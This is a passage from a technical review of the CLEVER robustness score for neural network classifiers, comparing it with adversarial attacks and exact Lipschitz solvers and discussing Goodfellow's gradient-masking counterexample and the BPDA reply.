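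*A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a less favourable result. The average CLEVER score was 0.370 for VGG16, 0.215 for Inception-v3 and 0.126 for ResNet-50, so VGG16 was the most robust by that measure. Yet VGG16 had the lowest accuracy under all three attacks at all three noise levels, even counting only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack. However, images that are very hard to attack can dominate an average score, whereas accuracy under a tiny fixed perturbation, here at most 0.3 of a brightness step, depends on the images that are easiest to attack.

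Wang and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts which images an attack will succeed on. They drew one histogram of scores for the images where the attack succeeded and one for those where it failed, and measured the overlap, which would be zero for a perfect predictor. The overlap ranged from about 7.5% to 19%, so the score separates most images but not all. Their own measure had a smaller overlap, about 1% to 11%, but the comparison favours it because it uses the direction of the attack it is predicting.

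Average scores also depend on the choice of images. *SPADE* (2021) proposes a method for finding a network's least robust inputs and compares the average score of ten such images with that of ten random ones. For one MNIST network, the average was more than 3,000 times smaller on the selected images.

Some later comparisons use the name CLEVER for something else, so they are hard to count as evidence for or against the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, rank four CIFAR-10 models by a quantity they call CLEVER and get a different order from the CW and PGD attacks (PGD is closely related to I-FGSM). Their derivation equates the CLEVER score with the gradient norm instead of dividing the margin by that norm, so high values mean low robustness. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection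 Systems* (2026) reports an average distance under the same name.

Researchers have also used the score to compare defences outside image recognition. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) reports average untargeted scores of 0.0056 for a device identification model, 0.0058 after distillation and 0.0045 after adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. By these scores, adversarial training made the model less robust. On images, however, adversarial training has held up best of the defences against strong attacks, so a drop in the score is a reason to run attacks before discarding the defence.

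### Stronger attacks

The attacks in the 2018 comparison were strong for their time. *AttackBench* (2024) later tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks in 815 experiments, and none reached 100% on its measure of optimality. The distortion found by any single attack, including CW, may therefore be larger than necessary.

An image's score doesn't depend on the attack, and its smallest known distortion can only fall as new attacks are found. New attacks can therefore add violations of the bound but can't remove any. The 0% for MobileNet with the runner-up as target means only that the CW attack, as run in 2018, found no violation among at most 100 images.

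Rankings can move either way when the attack changes, unlike the count of violations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) evaluated a large collection of image classifiers under two protocols, one of them AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that needs no manual tuning. Under AutoAttack, the average robustness score fell from 0.2 to 0.04, and only adversarially trained models kept accuracies of around 0.6 to 0.7. The rank correlation between the two protocols was 0.64. A CLEVER ranking that agrees with the ranking from one attack may therefore agree poorly with the ranking from a stronger one.

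There seems to be no published study that correlates CLEVER scores with AutoAttack results. Such a test is feasible, since *GREAT Score* (2023) reports one for another attack-free measure, based on a network's margins on images from a generative model. On ImageNet models, that measure had a rank correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. A similar result for CLEVER would support using it to shortlist networks or to flag fragile ones for closer testing. It still wouldn't make any single score a valid lower bound, and the 2018 data already include images that violate the bound.

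## Experiments: sampled estimates compared with exact Lipschitz constants

Small networks allow a stricter test of CLEVER than attacks do. For a network with a few dozen hidden units, a solver can compute the true local Lipschitz constant or minimum distortion, so CLEVER's error can be calculated directly.

### How the exact methods work

LipMIP gives every ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). It expresses the network's output, its gradient and the gradient's norm as linear inequalities in these variables and the input. A mixed-integer solver then searches the on/off combinations for the largest gradient norm, skipping groups of combinations that provably cannot contain it.

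*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a different method, lipDT. It divides the region into boxes and bounds the gradient norm in each one using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. It then discards the boxes that cannot contain the maximum, halves the others along every axis, and repeats until the upper and lower bounds on the maximum are close together.

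### Errors in both directions

Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER with LipMIP on two kinds of network, measuring perturbations in ℓ∞. They trained 20 networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and computed the Lipschitz constant in 20 balls of radius 0.1 with random centres. They also trained 20 networks on synthetic data with ten inputs and two classes, and computed the constant over all inputs with values between 0 and 1. They ran CLEVER at its original settings, with 512,000 points, and also estimated the constant as the largest gradient norm among 1,000 random points.

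If the estimated Lipschitz constant is (1 + e) times the true constant, the resulting radius is 1/(1 + e) times the Lipschitz radius, as long as the cap R does not apply. An estimate that is 50% too low therefore doubles the radius, while one that is 50% too high cuts it by a third. The table applies this conversion to the average errors.

| Method | MNIST: constant | MNIST: radius | Synthetic: constant | Synthetic: radius |
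|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 samples | −42% | 72% too large | −33% | 49% too large |
| CLEVER | −37% | 59% too large | +28% | 22% too small |
| LipLP | +39% | 28% too small | +362% | 78% too small |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 39% too small | +388% | 80% too small |
| LipSDP | +114% | 53% too small | +39% | 28% too small |
| Product of layer norms | +213% | 68% too small | +997% | 91% too small |

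The last four methods give proven upper bounds. LipLP is LipMIP with fractional values allowed for the on/off variables, which makes the problem much easier to solve. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, to bound the constant for ℓ2 perturbations, so Jordan and Dimakis rescaled its results for ℓ∞. All four methods overestimated the constant, by 39% to 997%, so they can yield very pessimistic radii.

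CLEVER's fitted endpoint is never below the largest sampled norm, so the largest of its 512,000 norms on MNIST must also have been at least 37% below the true constant on average. CLEVER used 512 times as many points as plain sampling and extrapolated from their norms, but its error was only five percentage points lower.

On the synthetic data, the extrapolation overestimated the true Lipschitz constant by 28%. All of this excess came from the fitted curve, because no sampled gradient norm can exceed the true constant.

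Jordan and Dimakis give average errors, which can hide large errors on individual regions. If half the synthetic regions had an error of −40% and half had +96%, the average would be +28%, but half the radii would be 67% too large. The average error also understates the effect on the radius. The ratio of estimated to true radius is 1/(1 + e), where e is the relative error in the Lipschitz estimate. This function is convex, so the average ratio is at least the ratio computed from the average error, which is 1.59 on MNIST.

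CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be too high or too low, so a user doesn't know on which side of it the true constant lies. A sample maximum is always too low and a sound bound is always too high, so neither has this problem. A fixed safety factor cannot correct CLEVER's errors. Multiplying every estimate by 1.59 would remove the average error on MNIST, but it would raise the excess on the synthetic data from 28% to 104%. The errors also distort comparisons between networks. If CLEVER made the MNIST error on one of two equally robust networks and the synthetic error on the other, their scores would differ by a factor of two.

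Jordan and Dimakis repeated the tests for ℓ1 perturbations. On MNIST, CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant was 38% too low in balls of radius 0.1 and 27% too low in balls of radius 0.2. It was 13% too low on networks with 16 inputs and random weights, and about 4% too high on the synthetic data. The printed table lists the 4% error under LipMIP and zero error under CLEVER, but the two rows appear to be swapped, judging by the running times. All the MNIST errors are in the unsafe direction, as expected when a fixed number of samples has to cover 784 dimensions.

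Training may make the problem worse. On a synthetic data set with two inputs, Jordan and Dimakis found that the absolute errors of several estimators grew during training. The errors also grew with network width, although the true constant rose only slightly.

CLEVER was also not especially fast at this scale. It took 21 seconds per region on MNIST, compared with 69 seconds for LipMIP and two milliseconds for Fast-Lip, whose bound never underestimates the Lipschitz constant.

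### An outlier on a network with one input

Sampled estimates can be wrong even in one dimension. Zhou and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of 3 to 3,000 units to fit eleven data points between −5 and 5. Random samples cover an interval densely, so CLEVER should be accurate here, and it mostly was. Its estimates were almost always slightly below lipDT's, by about 1% on average.

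For the network with 3,000 units, Zhou and colleagues also ran CLEVER repeatedly during training. It returned about 127 at epoch 251 and less than 4 at all the other epochs. Training is random enough that such a jump could be real, and CLEVER alone cannot show whether it was. lipDT gave a constant of 2.4456 for epoch 251, so CLEVER's estimate was 52 times too high and a score based on it would be 52 times too small.

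Rounding aside, no sampled slope can have exceeded 2.4456, so nearly all of the estimate of 127 must have come from the fit. A reverse Weibull curve with a large shape parameter can have its endpoint far above the data, which may have happened here. The error was in the safe direction because it understated robustness, but anyone using the score to monitor training would have wrongly concluded that robustness had suddenly collapsed.

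### Rounding errors in sound methods

The same paper contains a warning about the exact methods. Zhou and colleagues generated a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and chose a square around the point where the boundaries of the two hidden units cross. The square extends 10⁻⁷ in each direction from its centre. Near the crossing, the two ReLUs form four on/off combinations, and the gradient norm of the first output for each combination can be calculated from the weights in the paper. The last column shows which methods returned each norm as the Lipschitz constant.

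| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Gradient norm | Returned by |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | none |
| on | off | 0.3227 | lipDT |
| off | on | 0.2816 | CLEVER |
| on | on | 0.0411 | LipMIP, Fast-Lip, ZLip |

The true constant is 0.3227. LipMIP, Fast-Lip and ZLip, a later method by Jordan and Dimakis, have proofs that their results are never too low, yet all three returned about 0.0411, which is 87% too low. A radius based on that value would be almost eight times too large. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to floating-point error. The inputs in this example have absolute values between 4 and 8, where single-precision numbers are about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart. A single-precision program therefore rounds all the points in the square to at most two values per coordinate and can lose whole pieces of the region.

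CLEVER was 12.7% too low in this example, but rounding probably explains that error as well. If the crossing point is near the centre of the square, the piece with norm 0.3227 fills about 1.4% of the square. About 14 of every 1,024 random points should then land in that piece, so the sampling is unlikely to have missed it by chance.

lipDT avoids the problem by using arithmetic of adjustable precision and always rounding its ranges outwards. Its upper limit was 0.3227 from the start. Its lower limit stayed at 0.0411 until the fifth round of halving, when it also reached 0.3227.

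The example is artificial, and when Zhou and colleagues enlarged the region around the same centre, CLEVER, LipMIP, Fast-Lip and ZLip all eventually agreed with lipDT. On an MNIST network with a ball of radius 0.001, the estimates from the three nominally sound methods were again too low, but only in the eighth decimal place. CLEVER matched lipDT to six digits there, which was easy because the gradient norm hardly varied within the ball. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the errors of 28% and 37% that Jordan and Dimakis measured on much larger regions. But because of rounding, a proof that a method is sound does not guarantee that a program implementing it is sound. An attacker can exploit this gap, as the networks built by Szász and colleagues demonstrate.

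### Exact minimum distortions

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to compute the exact ℓ∞ minimum distortion for two small MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. They compared it with the CLEVER score and the results of the CW attack and Fast-Lin, a companion to Fast-Lip that gives a certificate by bounding the network's output between two linear functions. Each figure is an average over 100 images.

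| Network | Target class | Fast-Lin certificate | CLEVER score | Exact distortion | CW distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Runner-up | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 2 layers | Random | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers | Least likely | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 3 layers | Runner-up | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 3 layers | Random | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
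| 3 layers | Least likely | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

Across the six rows, the average CLEVER scores are 53% to 57% of the exact value, while the Fast-Lin certificates are 29% to 46% of it. This is CLEVER's best result in any comparison with exact values.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the score is close to the true minimum distortion. The attack was closer, at 4% to 19% above the minimum. The score also ranked the two networks wrongly for the runner-up class, where the three-layer network has a lower score but a larger exact distortion, though only by 2%. It ranked them correctly for the other two target classes.

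These averages do not rule out scores that are too high on single images, and Weng and colleagues did not publish results per image. Such scores should be rarer here than on Inception-v3, where the average ℓ2 score was about 80% of the average attack distortion. Here the average is 55%, so a score is too high only if it is more than about 1.8 times its usual share of the minimum distortion.

The result is compatible with the large errors that Jordan and Dimakis found. A score 59% larger than the Lipschitz radius is still below the minimum distortion if the radius is less than 63% of that distortion. Comparing scores with distortions can therefore miss an underestimate of the Lipschitz constant, because the looseness of the Lipschitz bound offsets it. This offset is not guaranteed on other networks.

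Reluplex was too slow for larger networks. It took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image on average for the two-layer network, depending on the target class, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours for the three-layer network. For networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues could only compare the score with a certified lower bound and with the distortion found by the CW attack, which is an upper bound. With random targets and two layers, the certified bound was 0.031, the score 0.071 and the CW distortion 0.129. With four layers, the certified bound fell to 0.008, while the score was 0.079 and the CW distortion 0.130. The true minimum distortion for the four-layer network could be anywhere between those bounds, which differ by a factor of 16, so the comparison can neither confirm nor refute the score.

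### Sampled lower bounds and sound upper bounds

The Lipschitz constant can be bracketed in the same way, between the largest sampled gradient norm and any sound upper bound. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) reports both bounds for the global constants of random networks. For its most densely connected network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, sampling gave 1.86 and the paper's own sound method gave 2.68. For a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 units, the figures were 0.62 and 2.05, more than a factor of three apart. Another sound method gave tighter bounds where it could run, but it ran out of memory on both of these networks.

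In September 2025, Nazarov and colleagues published newer comparisons using networks trained to distinguish MNIST 1s from 7s. They tested uniform sampling and their adaptive method. The sampled values in the table are from uniform sampling, and the upper bounds are from LipSDP.

| Hidden layers | Samples | Largest sampled norm | Exact constant | Sound upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 77.08 | 77.09 | 100.8 |
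| 8, 8 | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.25 | 104.7 |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | 277.2 | 349.7 | 479.5 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | 89.87 | unknown | 126.0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | 94.15 | unknown | 429.1 |

Sampling was nearly exact on the two smallest networks, but with two layers of 20 units its estimate was 21% too low, which would make a robustness radius computed from it 26% too large. Adaptive sampling reduced the error to 17%. These figures make the sampling methods look more accurate than they are, because Nazarov and colleagues ran each method five times and kept the best result.

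On the other four networks, adaptive sampling found practically the same maximum as uniform sampling. A ReLU network has finitely many gradients, so both samplers can easily land in the same linear piece without finding the steepest one. On the network with two layers of 8 units, both gave 79.02, while the true constant was 79.25.

Nazarov and colleagues present the last row as evidence that LipSDP's bound is very loose, since it is 356% above their estimate. But LipMIP did not finish within its five-minute limit on this network, so the true constant could be anywhere between 94 and 429. The sound bound may well be looser than the sampled estimate, given how accurate sampling was on the smallest networks, but the row does not establish this. Sampling can also be far off, as it was on the network with layers of 20 units.

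### The size of network that exact and sound methods can handle

In the same experiments, Nazarov and colleagues measured how large a network each method could handle in 60 seconds, using untrained networks with 64 units per hidden layer. LipMIP handled three hidden layers, or 192 units, and LipSDP handled nine, or 576 units. Sampling 50,000 points was possible for up to eleven layers, or 704 units, but it gives no upper bound. They report that the best semidefinite methods could handle shallow networks with hundreds of units per hidden layer, which are far smaller than many networks in practical use.

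The number of units is only a rough guide to difficulty. LipMIP solved the trained network with two layers of 20 units in 6 seconds, but did not finish within two minutes on the one with three layers of 8 units. For lipDT the number of inputs matters most, because halving a box along each of its n inputs produces 2ⁿ boxes. Ten inputs, about the most it can handle, give 1,024 boxes, and an MNIST image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. The running time of lipDT grows only about linearly with the width and depth of the network.

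Stopping an exact solver early can save time and still give a sound upper bound. On networks trained on synthetic data, where LipMIP needed 60 seconds on average, Jordan and Dimakis found that stopping it after about 15 seconds gave a bound that was 70% too high. Getting within 9% took 51 seconds, so most of the time went into tightening the bound.

LipMIP computes exact constants only for norms that linear inequalities can describe, such as ℓ1 and ℓ∞, so the comparisons with it do not test CLEVER for ℓ2 perturbations, where most of CLEVER's violations against attacks occurred. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) describes an exact method for any ℓp norm. The method splits the region along ReLU boundaries, bounds the gradient norm in each part, and continues until the bound is as tight as the user wants. CLEVER can therefore be compared with exact ℓ2 constants on small networks.

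Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip can analyse networks with more than 10,000 neurons, but their bounds become very loose. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per layer, the CW attack needed an average ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.024 for random targets. Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0017, about 14 times smaller, and Fast-Lip certified 0.0003, about 80 times smaller. The ImageNet networks that CLEVER can score are far too large for the exact methods, so CLEVER's error on them is unknown.

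## Counterexamples: gradient masking and the reply to it

A network built to have a known vulnerability can test the CLEVER score at any network size. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) built one that gets a high score but is still easy to fool. It uses gradient masking, which is any property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative without removing its adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, so the model looks robust even though small perturbations still change its answer.

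### How gradients become masked

Rounding is the simplest cause. If a network rounds each input value to one of 256 levels, a tiny change usually doesn't affect the rounded value, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression also includes a rounding step. Saturation has a similar effect. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which flattens as u grows. Above about u = 17, the output in single precision is exactly 1 and the computed slope is exactly 0.

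Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also identified random transformations of the input and very deep computations, in which gradients can vanish or explode, as causes of gradient masking. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

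Masking also occurs in networks without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell marked from empty bubbles on US ballots. One of them kept 100% accuracy under a standard attack, even when the attack could change every pixel completely. The cause was the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. With logits as far apart as 49.2 and −48.6, the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient of the usual loss is zero. When the attack followed the difference between the logits instead, accuracy fell to 0%.

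Attacks need the gradient's direction, while CLEVER uses only its size, so the two can fail on different networks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) studied a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. Its gradients were misleading and also large, with an average norm of 0.74 at the test images, against 0.07 to 0.25 for three undefended networks. These are gradients of the loss at the images themselves, whereas CLEVER uses gradients of the margin some distance away. Still, large gradients would generally lower a CLEVER score, which is an error on the safe side. The score becomes too high when masking makes the gradients small.

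### A staircase in front of a vulnerable network

Goodfellow's construction starts with an ordinary network that has no defence. Let its margin be g(x). Before the input reaches the network, a staircase function rounds each value up to the next multiple of 1/c:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With c = 255, the staircase changes each pixel by less than 0.004. The new margin is g(h(x)).

By the chain rule, the slope of the new margin in each pixel is the slope of g times the slope of h. The slope of h is zero except at the jumps, and a random point lands on a jump with probability zero. All 512,000 sampled gradients are therefore zero, so CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and the score equals the cap, R = 5, as it did for the one-neuron network.

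The network is about as vulnerable as before. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.5 on the undefended MNIST convolutional network in the CLEVER experiments. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is 0.054 per pixel, or almost 14 stairs, so rounding is unlikely to undo it. A score of 5 is more than three times the attack's average distortion.

Goodfellow points out a gap in this version. The theorem behind CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz functions, and a staircase isn't one because it jumps by 1/255 at each step. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp. The result has a finite Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps makes the probability of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small.

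### How narrow the ramps have to be

Goodfellow's figure shows ramps one fifth as wide as a stair, so the slope for a single pixel is zero with probability 80%. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and on average 157 of them would be on a ramp. The probability that none is on a ramp is 0.8^784, or about 10⁻⁷⁶, so practically every sample would have a non-zero gradient.

These wide ramps would lower the ℓ2 score. Each ramp climbs a full stair in a fifth of the stair's width, so its slope is 5. A fifth of the pixels contribute to the gradient, each five times as much as usual, so the squared norm grows by a factor of 0.2 × 25 = 5 and the norm by a factor of about 2.2.

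Masking requires far narrower ramps. The table gives the probability that at least one of 512,000 samples has a pixel on a ramp.

| Ramp width as a share of a stair | Slope of the ramp | MNIST (784 values) | CIFAR-10 (3,072) | ImageNet (150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 33% | 79% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 4% | 15% | 100% |
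| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 0.04% | 0.2% | 7% |

If ramps cover a 10⁻¹⁰ share of each pixel's range, an MNIST image has a 96% chance of getting the maximum score. In the other 4% of runs, at least one sample has a pixel on a ramp, which is likely to make its gradient enormous and the score almost zero. The theorem still holds, but the true Lipschitz constant is about 10¹⁰ times that of the original network, so the radius it guarantees is too small to be useful.

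Each ramp is the difference of two ReLUs, so the staircase is equivalent to an extra ReLU layer with very large weights. Its steep places are spread over the whole input space, whereas the one-neuron network on which sampling failed without any masking has a single steep place. Over distances longer than a stair, the new margin falls about as fast as the original one, so a user could detect the problem by comparing function values at well-separated points.

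### Finite precision and silent failure

Goodfellow also argues that a computer rounds every number to a finite number of bits, so a computed function changes only in jumps and is either constant or not Lipschitz. The theory's conditions would then never hold in practice.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A computer has only finitely many inputs, so some pair of them has the largest slope, and that slope is a Lipschitz constant. But it may differ from the Lipschitz constant of the formula the program is meant to compute. For example, when x + 2 is computed in single precision for x between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring inputs are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart and neighbouring outputs are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. The computed slope between two neighbouring inputs is therefore 0 or 4, although the true slope is 1.

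Rounding can matter more than this when the ramps are narrow. A ramp with a share of 10⁻¹⁰ is 4 × 10⁻¹³ wide, which for most pixel values is far less than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers, so a single-precision program would turn the ramp back into a jump. Goodfellow's own example is sigmoid units that saturate until their gradients round to zero. This rounding had already misled attack-based tests of a defence.

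CLEVER also gives no warning when gradient masking distorts its estimate, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or its gradients are masked. Goodfellow accepts that users who know about the masking may be able to work around it, for example by removing the staircase, and may then get reasonable estimates. But numerical errors are hard to foresee or detect.

### The reply

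Weng and colleagues replied in October 2018, in the paper that introduced the second-order score, that the BPDA technique could "safely" eliminate Goodfellow's concerns. In their code repository, *CLEVER*, they call the finite-precision argument "incorrect". The four parts of their reply succeed to different degrees.

CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax can't mask its gradients. This would have avoided the problem with the ballot classifiers, where the logits were informative and only the probabilities had saturated. Weng and colleagues conclude from the use of logits that saturated sigmoid units don't affect CLEVER either. That doesn't follow for sigmoid units inside the network, which Goodfellow's example was about, because using logits instead of probabilities doesn't change the slopes of earlier layers.

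CLEVER also samples many points around the input, so it is likely to find useful gradients when masking is confined to the input's immediate neighbourhood. Attacks take a small random first step for the same reason. The staircase masks gradients everywhere, so sampling further away doesn't help.

The third part of the reply is that CLEVER is a "white-box" tool, for designers who know how their network processes its input. Weng and colleagues say Goodfellow's concern applies to the black-box setting, where the user has to estimate slopes by comparing outputs. CLEVER uses backpropagation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation and gives the correct slope of 1 for x + 2. This is a good answer to the claim about ordinary rounding, but it doesn't address the staircase, whose exact slope is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow's argument assumes unlimited precision and doesn't involve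 estimating slopes from outputs.

The fourth part of the reply is that a designer with full knowledge of the network can replace the staircase, and this does address the example.

### BPDA step by step

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, to attack defences with non-differentiable steps. Many such defences transform the input in a way that barely changes it, so that h(x) ≈ x, and pass the result to an ordinary network. The slope of h is then useless, but its average over longer distances is close to 1. For CLEVER, the method works as follows:

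1. Sample a point x in the ball, as usual.
2. Apply the real transformation to get h(x).
3. Run the network on h(x) and backpropagate as far as the transformed input. This gives the gradient of g at h(x).
4. Treat the transformation as the identity function on the way back, so that this gradient passes through unchanged.
5. Use its norm as the sample for the reverse Weibull fit.

Suppose the input is a single number x, the margin is g(x) = 3 − 4x, and the staircase rounds up to the next multiple of 0.1. At x = 0.42 the network receives 0.5 and its margin is 1. The exact slope of the combined function there is 0, but BPDA returns −4, the network's slope at 0.5. Every sampled gradient has norm 4, so the score for the input x = 0 is 3/4 = 0.75.

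The general form of BPDA can replace any non-differentiable layer with a similar smooth function, but only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

BPDA worked well as an attack. One defence, which encoded each colour value as a row of zeros and ones, had kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. BPDA cut this to 30%. Athalye and colleagues also used BPDA to get round bit-depth reduction (storing each colour value with fewer bits) and JPEG compression, the two transformations that Weng and colleagues later tested.

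### The DenseNet experiment

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER with BPDA on the ImageNet DenseNet from the comparison with attacks. They computed ℓ2 scores for 100 random validation images, skipping any that the network misclassified, with 200 batches of 1,024 samples. One transformation cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower bits to zero, and the other was JPEG compression at quality 75. The last row gives the average Carlini–Wagner distortion for the same images.

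| | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit inputs | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Attack distortion | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

With BPDA, the two transformations lowered the average score by 19% to 28%, and all the averages were below the attack distortions. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations don't make the network intrinsically more robust.

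The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because BPDA assumes most of it. BPDA treats the transformation as the identity on the backward pass, so the gradients are those of the original network at slightly different points, and the score can hardly rise much. The repository accordingly tells users to expect roughly the same score with or without a transformation. Athalye and colleagues' attacks are better evidence, because they found adversarial examples for transformed inputs. Weng and colleagues list one attack distortion per target class, but not a separate one for each transformation, so their table can't show whether the scores for the transformed networks are below the distortions that would fool those networks.

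### Errors at the thresholds

An approximate gradient does little harm in an attack, because the attacker runs the real network on the final image and checks whether the answer has changed. CLEVER uses the approximate norm in the denominator of its score, with no such check.

The staircase with stairs of width 0.1 shows how the score can be wrong even without sampling error. The score for x = 0 was 0.75, and the fitted slope of 4 is exactly right for the network behind the staircase. But at x = 0.71 the staircase passes 0.8 to the network, and the margin falls to −0.2. A perturbation of 0.71 therefore produces an adversarial example that the score rules out. The score is wrong because a tiny change at a threshold moves the network's input by a whole stair.

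For ℓ∞ perturbations, the possible error is easy to bound. A change of size ε can move a rounded value by at most ε plus one stair width w, so the Lipschitz argument guarantees a radius of only

g(h(x))/L − w,

provided that L bounds the slope everywhere the rounded inputs can reach. In the example, this gives 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is safe. With 255 stairs, w is 0.004. The average ℓ∞ scores of the ImageNet networks in the original CLEVER paper were 0.001 to 0.003, so the correction would leave no guarantee at all. With Goodfellow's staircase, this worst case is also the normal one for stored 8-bit images. Their pixel values are multiples of 1/255, exactly at the jumps, so the slightest increase moves a pixel up a whole stair.

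Coarser rounding has larger jumps. Setting the lower five bits to zero leaves a pixel value of 32 unchanged but turns 31 into 0. Suppose 100 colour values in an image are at such a threshold and an attacker lowers each by one level. The perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.039, well below the average CLEVER score of 0.102 for 3-bit inputs with the runner-up class as the target. After rounding, however, the network's input moves by 1.25, six times the average distortion that changed the DenseNet's answer to the runner-up. This may not be enough to change the answer, because the attacker can only move these values downwards, but BPDA's gradients do not reflect the jumps.

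Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured a related effect in networks that round their hidden values to save memory. With 3-bit rounding, small perturbations shrank, but those larger than about 3 brightness levels grew, because they pushed values into a different rounding interval. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 39.3% for a full-precision network, 30.2% for a 5-bit version and 19.0% for a 4-bit version, although all three classified at least 93.9% of unmodified images correctly. Lin and colleagues backpropagated through the rounding as if it were the identity, so masking doesn't explain these differences. A score that ignores the rounding would miss part of this loss of robustness.

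With BPDA, the CLEVER score can also underestimate robustness, because it mostly describes the undefended network and leaves out any protection the transformation provides.

### Masking that the user doesn't recognise

To use BPDA, the user must know which part of the network masks the gradients and have a good stand-in for it. A rounding step written into the code is easy to find, but the ramp version is harder to spot because it is an ordinary layer of ReLUs and backpropagation runs through it without an error. Many networks now also round their internal values throughout, which *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes as a source of false security in models for phones and other small devices. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found severe masking in networks with rounded activations.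 They also cite earlier work suggesting that gradients from the usual identity stand-in may not represent the true ones.

If CLEVER stopped with a warning whenever all the sampled gradients were zero, it would catch the plain staircase but not the mixture 0.8h(x) + 0.2x, which still differs from x by less than 0.004 per pixel. The mixture's slope between jumps is 0.2, so every sampled gradient is about a fifth of the original network's instead of zero. An MNIST image with a score of 0.72, the average for the undefended convolutional network, would now score about 3.6, although an attack with a distortion of about 1.5 would still succeed. The gradient norms have practically the same distribution as before, only scaled down, so the reverse Weibull curve fits them just as well and the goodness-of-fit test gives no warning either.

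If the user recognises the mixture and applies BPDA to it, the score returns to about 0.72. Goodfellow had already accepted that removing a known staircase may give a reasonable estimate, so the two sides largely agree about masking that the user has identified. They still disagree about masking that the user hasn't noticed, and the reply gives no way to detect it. BPDA also doesn't address steep regions that random samples miss.

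### Detecting masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list four warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, attacks that don't use gradients do better than those that do, an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images, and random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Every masking defence they knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they don't claim that the list is complete.

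Several researchers have tried to measure such signs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that an attack's search has gone wrong and tests them on more than 15 models. Gomes compared the direction of a one-step attack with that of an iterative attack. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.07 for a network trained on one-step attacks and 0.72 for a network trained on iterative attacks. However, it was only 0.06 for an undefended ResNet-18 that showed no masking, so a low value doesn't prove masking. Gomes notes that each architecture needs its own baseline.

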